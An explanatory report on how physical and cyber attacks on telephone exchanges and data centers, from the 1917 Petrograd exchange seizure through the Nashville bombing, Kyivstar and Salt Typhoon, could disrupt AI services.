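# Physical and Cyber Attacks on Telephone Exchanges and Data Centers, and the Threat to AI Services

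## How does an AI service depend on networks and buildings?

An artificial intelligence (AI) service, such as a chatbot, runs in a data center, a building or campus of servers with the power, cooling and network links they need. Users reach the service over telecommunications networks, which also run through buildings. The oldest type is the telephone exchange (also called a switching center or central office), whose switches connect the lines in an area to each other and to the wider network. Exchanges were targets of sabotage and war long before the internet existed. Commercial data centers became targets in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Damage to either kind of building can cut people off from AI, but who loses the service, and for how long, depends on where the damage occurs between the user and the data center.

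### From a phone to a rack of AI chips

When someone types a question into a chatbot app, the phone sends it by radio to a nearby mobile mast, or over Wi-Fi to a home router and then along a fiber or copper line toward a street cabinet. Engineers call this first stretch the access network. *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communications Providers* (2024), from the British telecoms regulator Ofcom, describes the access network and the layers behind it. Networks in other countries have much the same layers.

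Every other app on the phone uses the same mast or line, and often there is no second one. Ofcom accepts single points of failure here because duplicating every link would cost too much. A power cut is one ordinary cause of failure here. Ofcom considers about four hours of backup power good practice for new street cabinets, since roughly 93% of British power cuts end sooner. It has set no such figure for mobile masts. *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026), from the trade site ISPreview, compared the June 2026 revision of the guidance with the original and found a new call for "robust measures" but no number of hours. The damage from a failure at this point stays local.

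The request moves from the mast or cabinet to an aggregation site, which gathers traffic from many such points. The larger aggregation sites are usually in telephone exchanges, which were originally built to handle calls. Each customer's line ends at a large frame of terminals, and jumper wires connect the frame to a switch. The switch either joins two local lines or sends the call along trunk cables to another exchange. A local switch may serve anywhere from a few hundred to 100,000 lines. A chatbot request goes through broadband and mobile equipment instead of the telephone switch, but that equipment is often in the same building and depends on the same power supply and cable routes as the area's phone calls.

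An operator partly controls how much service it loses when one exchange fails, because with fewer, larger sites, each failure affects more people. Ofcom measures the loss in user-hours, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage in hours. On a fixed network, it treats 80,000 user-hours as significant, which could be 10,000 customers losing service for eight hours or 40,000 for two. It expects larger sites to have separate cable routes, and generators that staff can refuel while they run. The move away from the old telephone network has made service more vulnerable to power cuts. That network supplied its own backup power, so a landline could keep working for days, while broadband and mobile service may last far less time.

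The exchanges connect to the core, a small number of sites that perform functions the whole network needs. Aggregation sites typically outnumber core sites by 100 to 1,000 times. Two of the core's functions matter to nearly every chatbot request. Authentication checks that the phone or router belongs to a customer, and the domain name system (DNS) translates the chatbot's web name into a numerical address. If either function stops, the request can fail even when every cable is intact, and so can most of what the operator's other customers are doing online.

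Operators guard against this with redundancy (spare equipment, sites or copies of data that keep a failure from stopping the service) and failover (moving work from a failed machine or site to a working one). Ofcom expects failover between core sites to be automatic, with enough spare capacity at the surviving sites to take the extra load. It also expects each core site to withstand five days without grid power, a figure that the trade association Comms Council UK (2026) repeated in its June summary of the guidance. Redundancy can still fail if two cables run through the same duct and the duct is damaged, or if a software fault spreads from one machine to its backups.

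The request then leaves the operator's network at an interconnection point and crosses long-distance fiber, sometimes under the sea, to the cloud company that hosts the chatbot. Ofcom expects operators to keep several geographically separate routes to other networks. At the cloud company's entry point, computers direct the request to a data center with the capacity to answer it. Many unrelated services share these entry points. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic so that real users cannot reach it, can stop the request here without damaging anything.

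The rack is the last layer. A large AI model has to run on several chips at once, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server, holds 72. The chips produce the answer a fragment of a word at a time, and the text returns to the phone through the same layers in reverse order.

Network damage near users cuts them off from every online service. If an exchange burns down, tens of thousands of households may lose their chatbot, their bank's website and perhaps their emergency calls, but the chatbot keeps working for its other users. Damage near the chips that run the chatbot can take that one service away from people everywhere.

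### What a data center contains

Servers and networking equipment are the most expensive part of an AI data center. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, estimates the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Its *Methodology* divides this into $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. If a disaster destroyed a whole site, replacing the servers and networking would therefore cost more than rebuilding the walls and power supply.

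The servers hold AI chips, either graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's or custom designs such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, along with ordinary processors and memory. A fast internal network joins the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation or from a power plant on or near the site. At Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the company installed gas turbines to get power quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Batteries cover brief interruptions, and diesel generators cover longer ones. The generators can often supply the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI has found that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup.

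Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat, so the chillers, pumps and fans have to run whenever the chips do. GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and power losses. Computers called building control systems operate the power, cooling, fire protection and doors. Even undamaged servers can't provide an AI service if the power, cooling or network connection is lost.

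Some data centers host both AI and everyday cloud services, as Connor Martin noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Two of the three Yandex sites that Ukrainian drones hit in October 2026 hosted both.

### Zones, regions and two kinds of AI work

Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building by dividing their data centers into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centers, with power and networking separate from the other zones in the area. The zones in one geographic area make up a region. A service with copies in two zones can survive a fire in one of them, and a service with copies in two regions can survive a disaster that disables a whole metropolitan area. Using two regions costs more, and many customers don't do it.

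Laws that keep certain data inside national borders can also prevent an AI service from moving work abroad when its data centers fail. In *When data centres become targets*, Oliver Jabbour of the World Economic Forum argued that the March 2026 strikes exposed the limits of redundancy within one region. Once several zones fail together, the work has to move to another region, sometimes in another country.

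An AI service can move to another site only if that site also has suitable chips free and a copy of the model ready to run. How hard this is depends on whether the chips are needed for training or inference. Training, the long computation that produces a model, may occupy a very large number of chips for weeks or months. A stoppage delays the next model but doesn't interrupt today's chatbot if the chatbot runs elsewhere. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, is easy to divide among sites because any site with the model and enough chips can do it, but users notice within seconds when it stops. Jabbour cites a McKinsey estimate that inference will take up more than half of all AI computing by 2030. The dependence he describes extends well beyond chatbots to payments, logistics and hospitals with AI built into their daily operations.

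Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data center to experiment on models, train them and serve them to the public, and a single site can run many such jobs at once. Classifying sites as either "training" or "inference" would therefore be misleading. Losing one site could both delay a future model and reduce the capacity of a current service.

### How few sites hold the computing power?

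The largest AI data centers now draw as much electricity as cities. These five top Epoch AI's ranking from late November 2026. The power figures cover only the computing equipment, not cooling. The last column shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, would match each site's performance.

| Site | Chip owner | Known users | Power (megawatts) | Computing power (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
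| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The data center figures are outside estimates, and about one in five will be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion in October and Abilene at $31.2 billion in November. Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by August, before its latest expansion. A larger site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

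The five sites in the table hold around 13% of the world's AI computing capacity, a large share for five sites but far less than most of it. This estimate combines two figures. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold roughly 46% of global capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%, and the five sites account for 28% of the 99 sites' power. Epoch AI's range puts the five sites' share anywhere from 8% to 22%. The estimate also assumes that computing capacity follows power, which it does only loosely.

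For a user of one chatbot, a data center's share of that company's computing power matters more than its share of the world's, and it can be much larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had a million H100 equivalents or more at the end of 2025, with about half a million of them on one Amazon campus in Indiana. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 of its 600,000 to 700,000 in two Memphis data centers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million in all. The Abilene site alone now has well over half that number, although OpenAI's total has certainly grown since.

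More and more AI computing power is concentrated at single sites, and the record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But the fastest-growing developers also spread their computing across sites, because they rent chips wherever they can find them. During 2026 Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and expanded at other sites too. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own machines, which Epoch AI estimates may add about a quarter to the capacity behind each developer's models. Some of that capacity could serve as a reserve in an emergency if it were not already in use. However, large idle reserves seem unlikely, because in May 2026 Epoch AI described the supply of AI computing as tight, with chip rental prices up by about 30% that year.

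### Three kinds of harm

An attack on an exchange or a data center can interrupt a service, destroy data or equipment, or steal or alter information. An interrupted service comes back as it was once someone restores the power or splices the cable, though a missed emergency call or a failed payment may have lasting consequences.

Repairing a facility does not restore the chips and data destroyed in it. Replacing chips takes money and time, and lost data can be recovered only if a copy survived elsewhere. In September 2026, Amazon told customers that it could not recover data stored only at two of its bombed Gulf facilities, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Most customers had already resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still access.

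Theft and tampering may leave the service running normally. A spy who listens to calls, or copies the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, has good reason to keep the service running, and a spare data center cannot undo the leak. Because the main defenses are also different (encryption and strict access control), Ofcom leaves most of that subject to a separate British code on telecoms security. Interruption and destruction, by contrast, depend on buildings, cables and power, and on whether a working copy exists somewhere else. A single intruder can cause all three kinds of harm, for instance by copying a company's files before erasing them.

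## How have telephone exchanges been attacked, and what did it achieve?

Some attackers have wanted to capture telephone exchanges and use them, and others to destroy them. The captures came first. In the early twentieth century, operators connected most calls by hand, and one building might handle a large share of a capital's calls, so whoever controlled the operators could decide who talked to whom.

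### Exchanges as prizes

In Petrograd (now St. Petersburg), both sides in the October Revolution used that power. On October 24, 1917, by the Russian calendar of the time, the Provisional Government had the lines to the Bolsheviks' headquarters disconnected. The next morning Bolshevik soldiers and sailors occupied the exchange, restored their own lines and cut nearly all of those to the Winter Palace, where ministers were waiting for loyal troops. The palace fell that night. The Bolsheviks had achieved what they wanted by seizing the exchange, but keeping it running was harder. A few days later officer cadets recaptured the building and lost it within hours. Many of the operators walked out, and the Bolsheviks had to put volunteers on the switchboards.

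The rebels in Dublin's Easter Rising had failed at the same task a year and a half earlier. On April 24, 1916, they occupied the General Post Office and shut down its telegraph, but they never took the nearby telephone exchange in Crown Alley. By one account, some rebels turned back when an old woman told them that the building was full of soldiers. It was unguarded, and British troops moved in some hours later. Operators kept the exchange working through the fighting, so the army could use it to coordinate the reinforcements that forced the rebels to surrender on April 29. The British had artillery and far more men, so they would probably have won without the exchange, but it probably helped them win sooner.

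A workers' committee dominated by the CNT, the anarchist trade union, had run Barcelona's telephone exchange since the Spanish Civil War began in 1936. Its members could listen to officials' calls and interrupt them, and they reportedly did so to the president of Spain. On May 3, 1937, the Catalan government sent police to take the building. They got no further than the lower floors, and the shooting spread into several days of street battles. The government ended up in control of the exchange, but the fighting had killed hundreds of people.

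People planning a coup or an uprising wanted a working exchange so that they could send orders across a city, find out what their opponents were doing and, if they won, start governing immediately. Wrecking the switchboards would have cut off their own calls as well as their opponents'. An air force attacking from a distance didn't have this reason to spare exchanges.

### Bombing the telephone network in Iraq and Serbia

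When the US-led coalition went to war with Iraq in January 1991, its planners hoped to cut Saddam Hussein off from the army occupying Kuwait. Much of that army's communication ran over the civilian telephone network, so coalition aircraft bombed exchanges and relay towers, starting in Baghdad on the first night, and later bombed bridges that carried cables.

Civilians lost most of their telephone service. A United Nations mission in March 1991 found almost no working telephone system in Iraq, and a second mission that summer estimated that about 400,000 of 900,000 lines were damaged. Iraqi engineers patched some exchanges within months, but full repair took years, partly because sanctions restricted equipment imports.

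The bombing did enormous damage to civilian telephone service, but it affected military command less and only partly met the coalition's aim. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study directed by the political scientist Eliot Cohen for the US Air Force, concluded that the bombing disrupted communications between Baghdad and its forces but did not sever them. The government kept ordering missile launches, and in late February it ordered its army out of Kuwait. The planners had underestimated how many alternative routes Iraq's network had and how well the Iraqis could restore it.

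NATO faced a similar network in Serbia in 1999. Its aircraft hit radio relays, broadcasting sites and some telephone facilities, including the main post office and exchange in Pristina, the capital of Kosovo. NATO officials described the system as highly redundant, because military traffic could move between commercial telephone lines, fiber, microwave links and radio. Such shared use also makes it harder to determine whether a network is a lawful target. Counts of the lines cut are harder to find than for Iraq. The best-documented single strike, on the state broadcaster's headquarters in Belgrade, killed 16 people and took its television off the air for about three hours. Yugoslav commanders kept enough control of their forces to withdraw them from Kosovo in good order that June. NATO wanted this withdrawal, but it is hard to credit much of it to the strikes on communications, because it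 followed 11 weeks of bombing of many other kinds of target, along with Russian diplomatic pressure.

### 140 West Street, September 11, 2001

Verizon's switching center at 140 West Street in Lower Manhattan stood across the street from the World Trade Center. On September 11, 2001, debris from the twin towers damaged it, but the worst damage came at about 5:20 p.m., when 7 World Trade Center, a 47-story building next door, collapsed against it. According to the National Research Council's *The Internet Under Crisis Conditions* (2003), that collapse crushed walls and underground cable vaults, and the exchange began to flood. Service failed gradually that evening.

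About 34,000 customers lost telephone service, 14,000 of them businesses and the rest households. Together they had around 300,000 voice lines, because a large company may rent thousands. By Verizon's count, the building also carried about 3.5 million data circuits, two million of which only passed through it. Engineers soon restored about 80% of this passing traffic by routing it around the building, but each line that ended at West Street needed a new endpoint.

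The damage was worst below ground. Mendyk's *Verizon* (2003), an article in the trade magazine eWeek, reported that about 300 of the 500 underground cables feeding the building were damaged or unusable, many because of water from broken mains. Overloaded generators eventually failed. In an early statement, Verizon described three or four major holes in the building that had let water and dirt into the computer equipment. Workers were pumping out the basement so they could restore power with generators.

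Verizon put about 3,000 technicians and managers on the job. They hung new cables out of the windows, ran them down to the street and spliced them, wire by wire, into undamaged conduits a few blocks away. A spare connection to an exchange on Canal Street had not taken over by itself, but technicians ran cable above ground to an intact stretch of it, which Mendyk estimated saved weeks of digging.

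Large customers came back first. The New York Stock Exchange reopened on Monday, September 17, less than a week after the attack, and traded a record of more than 2.3 billion shares that day, while network traffic ran at two to three times its normal volume, according to EC&M's *Verizon recovery effort*. Verizon had restored or redirected two-thirds of the 300,000 voice lines while rubble still blocked part of the cable vault. If a firm's building was closed, redirecting could mean sending its calls to another office. By November 12, two months after the attack, Verizon had restored more than 90% of the lines cut off in the area. Some lines took months to restore, and eWeek's *Some NYC Lines Still Dark; Firms Turn to VoIP* (2001) found businesses on Broad Street that had given up waiting and were making their calls over the internet.

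The attack barely affected the internet outside New York. The National Research Council cites measurements showing that the reachable share of selected sites fell by 8% for a few minutes after the first tower collapsed. Routing was nearly normal again within 15 minutes, although 1% to 2% of routes stayed disturbed for almost a day. Some of these belonged to providers in Italy, Germany, Romania and South Africa, which depended on links through New York.

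The attackers chose the towers, and nothing suggests that they were also targeting the telephone exchange. The damage to it contributed to the longest closure of the US stock markets since the 1930s. But *Potential Terrorist Attacks* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, shows that the loss of telephone service was only one cause of the closure. The stock exchanges' own facilities were largely undamaged, but important brokers and banks had lost offices as well as connections.

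Verizon redesigned its Manhattan network afterward so that less of it depended on one address. It moved many residential lines to smaller exchanges and routed more New Jersey-bound calls through midtown. It also installed 18 fiber rings, in which traffic can reverse direction when one stretch fails. New York already had such rings when the attack happened, and some of them rerouted traffic automatically after the towers fell. But they could survive only one break, and the collapse of 7 World Trade Center caused a second. Verizon could spread the load only so far, because most of the Wall Street lines still had to end at West Street.

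### The Nashville bombing

At about 6:30 a.m. on December 25, 2020, Anthony Quinn Warner blew up a motorhome outside an AT&T building in downtown Nashville, Tennessee. A recording from the vehicle had warned people to leave, and police were clearing the street. The explosion killed Warner, injured several other people and damaged dozens of buildings. The AT&T building held connection points for the region's internet traffic and equipment for local mobile, broadband and television service.

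Nearly everyone's phone kept working for several hours. The FirstNet Authority, the federal agency responsible for a nationwide mobile network that AT&T builds and runs for emergency workers, reported that the communications equipment survived the blast and switched to batteries. But grid power was out, and the generators that should have taken over from the batteries never did. Accounts differ on what disabled them. In an early statement, the FirstNet Authority blamed flooding from two water mains that the bomb had broken. *Nashville Christmas Bombing*, published by APCO International, an association of emergency-communications professionals, attributes the loss of three generators to the blast itself. AT&T (2020), in updates posted during the outage, blamed a combination of the explosion, water and fire, which is probably the safest description.

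Around 11 a.m., Nashville's emergency-call center noticed that some 911 callers were getting a busy signal. Shortly before noon, the batteries ran out and the building lost all power before AT&T could finish moving traffic to other sites.

A crew with a portable generator might have prevented the outage if it had reached the equipment that morning. Stephen Martini, who ran Nashville's emergency-call center and was vice chairman of the Tennessee Emergency Communications Board, told the board in May 2021 that this lack of access was the primary cause of the 911 failures. Urgent Communications' *Tennessee board reports Nashville bombing impact on 911, future plans* reports the board's finding that officials kept AT&T out for almost 12 hours because the street was a crime scene and nobody yet knew whether the building was safe. An AT&T spokesperson quoted in Urgent Communications' *AT&T provides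 initial insights about FirstNet performance, recovery efforts after Nashville explosion* said crews also had to put out fires first. The batteries lasted less than half as long as the delay, so shortening it by a few hours would not have prevented the outage.

Once inside, workers found more than three feet of water in the basement. A fire flared up again overnight and forced them out. They drilled holes through the walls to run in power from generators outside, and later found more damage where the grid supply entered the building. According to APCO International, engineers powered equipment up and down in phases to dry it safely, which confused the call centers because service kept coming back and dropping out.

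Mobile service recovered well before some of the wired connections. The December rows come from AT&T's updates, and the last row comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Communications Dependencies Case Study* (2022).

| Date and time | State of the service |
|---|---|
| December 25, 5:00 p.m. | Much traffic rerouted; AT&T still seeking access to its equipment |
| December 26, 4:50 p.m. | Generators connected through the walls; power starting to return |
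| December 27, 8:20 a.m. | Four floors powered; over 65% of affected mobile sites working |
| December 27, 4:15 p.m. | 96% of the wireless network, 86% of home broadband and television and 60% of business services restored |
| December 28, 8:30 a.m. | Mobile network normal; nearly all home internet restored |
| December 29, 5:30 p.m. | Grid power about to return; crews activating the last wired equipment |
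| January 1 | Last emergency-call center back to normal |

#### Who lost service

The sources that describe the outage don't include an AT&T total for the people cut off, but the company waived extra data charges in 1,166 postal zones across seven states, from Alabama to Illinois. Most of the disruption was in Tennessee, Kentucky and Alabama. Nashville's airport halted flights for about three hours, some hospitals lost phones or electronic medical records, and shops took only cash, according to *Nashville bombing spotlights vulnerable voice, data networks*, an Associated Press report carried by the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY.

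The failure of 911 was the most dangerous effect. CISA reports that about 170 emergency-call centers were disrupted, while the Tennessee board counted 66. These figures may not conflict. APCO International lists 66 centers affected by the loss of power, plus more than 100 in four states that no longer received callers' numbers and locations automatically, which together come close to CISA's total. Dispatchers in the second group could often still answer calls, but callers had to be able to say where to send help.

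Nashville kept its 911 service because its technicians moved the calls onto an older set of dedicated telephone lines as soon as the trouble started. Neighboring counties could not do the same because the change required a remote connection to the AT&T building, which failed when the power went out. Some 911 centers received no explanation of the outage for six days. AT&T had sent alerts, but in some cases the bomb had damaged the link that should have delivered them.

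Emergency workers on the FirstNet network lost service too. AT&T sent truck-mounted masts linked by satellite, and the first was working within four hours of the batteries running out. CISA's figure of less than five hours for the FirstNet outage fits only the area around the building. The FirstNet Authority says nearly all the other affected users had service again within 48 hours.

#### What did the bomber want?

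The FBI (2021) judged that Warner acted alone and intended to kill himself, driven partly by paranoia and by beliefs from several conspiracy theories, though it added that only he knew his real reason. It concluded that he chose the place and time so that the explosion would have an impact with little risk of injuring others. It found no broader ideological motive and no sign of a specific grievance against anyone in or around the site, and it did not class the bombing as terrorism. By that account, he did what he meant to do. Investigators did not find that he had set out to attack a telephone network, so the regional outage may have been incidental.

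In August 2019, police received a tip that Warner was building bombs in his motorhome, but they never managed to speak to him. A five-person review panel later found "deficiencies" in the follow-up, although it said there was no way to know whether the bombing could have been prevented. The panel asked for better coordination and documentation of such cases, according to WPLN's *Nashville bombing report prompts changes to how police investigate explosives*.

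#### What officials recommended

CISA mainly advised emergency-call centers to stop relying on one telephone company. It recommended agreements with several providers, switches in different areas and spare equipment at any point whose failure would stop 911. It also recommended that emergency workers have accounts that give their calls priority when networks are congested. For operators, CISA suggested spreading generators around a property, protecting power equipment from floods and holding exercises that combine several failures. AT&T had planned for a power cut, but not for one combined with a flood, a fire and a police cordon.

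AT&T told the Tennessee board that it would study more flexible backup power and how to shut off electricity in its exchanges nationwide. It also began asking federal officials for a standard procedure to let repair crews into a crime scene when emergency calls depend on the repairs. This is arguably the most useful proposal, given what kept the crews out, but it depends more on police and fire departments than on AT&T.

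Within a year of the bombing, Tennessee had approved a new 911 contract. It gives each call center at least two physical connections routed through different locations, plus a wireless link, according to WPLN's *The Christmas Day bombing cut off emergency communications across Tennessee* (2021). AT&T already supplied the redundant connections that the old arrangement required, but they evidently were not separate enough. Martini doubted that any single measure would have prevented the outage.

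### Do the cases follow a pattern?

Other attacks did not follow the pattern of Nashville, where the exchange lost power and flooded, but the switches survived and the operator rerouted service sooner than anyone expected. In Iraq, bombs wrecked exchanges directly, as accidental fires have done in peacetime. At West Street, water and failing generators made the outage much worse, but crushed cables would have cut off thousands of customers even if the power had stayed on. The exchanges of 1916, 1917 and 1937 mattered because people were fighting over equipment that still worked.

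The claim about rerouting is hardly more accurate. It holds for the Iraqi army and the New York Stock Exchange, but not for Iraqi households or small firms on Broad Street. In Nashville, observers disagreed about whether the recovery was quick. Brian Fontes, head of the National Emergency Number Association, called it "pretty amazing" that AT&T had restored some services within 24 to 48 hours. Greg Cothron, a member of the Tennessee board, had understood that calls would switch to another route immediately.

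A second path that avoided the damaged building mattered more than the type of damage. Nashville's police still had their radios, and they switched from their dead landlines and internet connections to another company's service, which their spokesperson called "actually rather seamless". Some hospitals had backup phones on a second network. Managers of the emergency dispatchers had already put old cellphones from a different carrier at each desk, and the dispatchers used them for outgoing calls.

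However, a customer who also has a contract with a second company may still depend on the first company's equipment. T-Mobile's customers had trouble as far away as Atlanta, 250 miles from the bomb, because T-Mobile used AT&T equipment to carry data from its own masts.

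## What have cyberattacks done to telephone and satellite networks?

The Nashville bomb disrupted service in several states because so many lines passed through one building. Hackers can cut off a whole country remotely, because a national operator runs its entire network from a few core systems. Some hackers have done this, while others have disabled customers' equipment or spied in secret.

### Kyivstar, December 2023

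On December 12, 2023, hackers shut down the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, disrupting service for some 24 million users, according to The Moscow Times (2024). If all of them lost service for one day, the outage totaled 576 million user-hours, about 7,000 times the level that Ofcom treats as significant on a fixed network. The most dangerous effect was that people could miss air-raid alerts, a risk RFE/RL reported in *Cyberattack On Ukraine's Kyivstar Will Cost Parent Veon Almost $100 Million*.

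Illia Vitiuk, head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told Reuters in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2024) that the attackers had wiped "almost everything," including thousands of PCs and virtual servers. One physical machine can run many virtual servers, so the number of machines may have been much smaller. Even undamaged masts are useless without a working core, and Vitiuk thought this was probably the first cyberattack to have "completely destroyed the core of a telecoms operator."

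Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said that the attackers had destroyed only some of the core's functions, The Record reported. His account fits the speed of the recovery better, unless the company had exceptionally good backups. By December 14, more than 90% of base stations in Ukrainian-controlled territory were working and customers across that territory could make calls, according to Kyivstar's parent company, VEON (2023). Mobile data returned later, region by region, starting in the west. Komarov said that Kyivstar had fully restored service by December 20, eight days after the attack.

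The hackers had been inside for much longer than that. The SBU found that they probably tried to break in by March 2023, had succeeded by May and had full access by about November. Vitiuk said they could have used that access to locate phones and intercept text messages, according to CyberScoop's *Russian hackers reportedly breached telecom network months before attack*. They revealed themselves by wiping the servers, and probably gave up a good place to spy from.

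Most of the expected cost came from compensating customers. VEON expected this to reduce its 2024 revenue by 3.6 billion hryvnias (about $95 million), according to TelecomTV's *Kyivstar completes preliminary assessment of the financial impact of the cyberattack*. The final figure may have been lower, because *Telecoms groups VEON posts yearly revenue boost despite Ukraine cyberattack* (Lo Nostro, 2025) reports a combined impact of $68 million that year from several problems in Ukraine, Bangladesh and Kazakhstan.

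### Unitel, July 2026

The closest parallel since then is the attack on Unitel, Angola's largest operator, which has about 21 million customers and 76% of the mobile market. Unitel detected the attack at 2:20 a.m. on July 28, 2026, and customers across the country lost calls and mobile data. The Record's *Cyberattack hits Angola’s largest telco hours before landmark stock debut* reported that the routers connecting Unitel to the rest of the internet stayed online while its traffic collapsed. This suggests a failure in the company's internal core systems rather than a cut cable or a flood of outside traffic.

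Unitel began restoring service the next day. By July 30 it had partial service in 13 of the 21 provinces but still no text messaging, according to BTW Media. Its fixed fiber and wireless services kept running throughout. Lusa's *Angola* (2026) reported that Unitel said it finished restoring calls, messages and data on August 5, after eight days. *Angola's Biggest Phone Network Is Back After 23 Days Offline* (Ncube, 2026) gives a much longer outage, probably because it includes secondary systems that Unitel was still repairing in August, so "23 days offline" overstates what most customers went through.

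No other Angolan operator's network failed, but few Unitel customers had a good alternative. Africell covers only six provinces, and Movicel, a technically insolvent rival, barely functions in many places, the journalist Rafael Marques de Morais wrote in allAfrica's *Angola* (2026). Africell soon reported "unprecedented" pressure on its network, according to Executive Digest's *Africell reforça infraestrutura* (2026). The outage also disrupted ride-hailing drivers and shops that relied on Unitel for card payments. Unitel's shares began trading the day after the attack, as planned. The company called the attack deliberate and targeted but had not named a culprit when it announced the recovery.

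Attacks on operators can also be much shorter, or slow a network without stopping it. On July 23, 2025, an attack knocked out 4G and 5G service across Luxembourg for more than three hours and disrupted internet access and online banking, according to CyberMaterial's *Luxembourg Probes Huawei Tech Outage* (2025). In October 2026, a denial-of-service attack on SkyNet, an internet provider in St. Petersburg, caused at least a week of slow connections and broken-up calls. Antoniuk's *Russian internet provider SkyNet reports outages after cyberattack claimed by Ukrainian hackers* (2026) adds that the hackers also claimed to have disabled 15,000 network devices, which SkyNet has not confirmed.

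### Viasat's modems, February 2022

The US company Viasat sells broadband through a satellite called KA-SAT. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of customers' modems dropped off the network and didn't try to reconnect, according to a Viasat report quoted in Vumetric's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* (2022). The attackers had disabled the modems with a wiper, malicious software that destroys data or makes machines unusable. BTW Media noted that the satellite and its ground stations were undamaged.

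Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites press reports that Ukraine's military used KA-SAT heavily and that a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that several thousand customers lost service in Ukraine and tens of thousands in other European countries, all in one consumer section of the network. iiab.live's *Viasat hack*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, cites a Reuters report that the outage also affected thousands of wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines kept generating electricity, but technicians could no longer monitor them remotely.

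Modems that couldn't connect to the network were hard to repair remotely, so Viasat shipped tens of thousands of replacements to its distributors. Many customers had to wait for a new modem to be delivered before their service was restored.

### Salt Typhoon

Unlike the attackers of Kyivstar, spies want the network to keep running. The US government ties a group known as Salt Typhoon to the Chinese state. The group had been active since at least 2019, but its break-ins at US telephone companies became public only in 2024. The victims included at least nine large US providers, among them Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

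The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. They also took customers' call records, and the FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. Such data can help an intelligence service track whom people talk to and where they go, even without the content of their calls, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned.

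The campaign reached well beyond US telephone companies. In August 2025, the FBI said the group had targeted more than 600 organizations in 80 countries, including governments, hotels, transport companies and military networks, according to Briefly's *China's Salt Typhoon gang still present in critical networks*. Some of these targets may not have been breached.

#### Have the operators got rid of them?

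Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that, in December 2024, US officials had no estimate of when operators would remove the hackers. One difficulty was that the hackers had altered the large, hard-to-monitor routers that carry operators' traffic (CISA, 2025).

T-Mobile had more success because it caught the intrusion early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center and cut the compromised system's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

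Later official statements seem to contradict each other:

- In 2025 Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, called the hackers "largely contained" and "dormant" in the telecom networks, in an interview summarized in FedScoop's *Salt Typhoon ‘largely contained’ in telecom networks*.
- In December 2025 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that intelligence agencies were giving him conflicting assessments. "I believe they're still inside," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025).
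- In February 2026 another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, described the threat as "still very, very much ongoing," as reported in CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026).

Both FBI statements can be true, since Leatherman was talking about the telecom networks and Machtinger about the group's activities in general. But neither said the operators' networks were free of intruders, and dormant hackers may still have a way in.

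A congressional report in August 2026 said that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States despite official efforts to push them out, according to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026). *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This is weak evidence against the carrier, because internet traffic crosses many companies' networks. Chinese experts quoted in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) said the accusations had no factual basis.

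#### Could better rules have kept them out?

Gallagher reports that a study CISA commissioned in 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks, and that CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it immediately would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. He may be partly right, because Machtinger said the hackers generally got in through basic weaknesses, which minimum standards are meant to fix.

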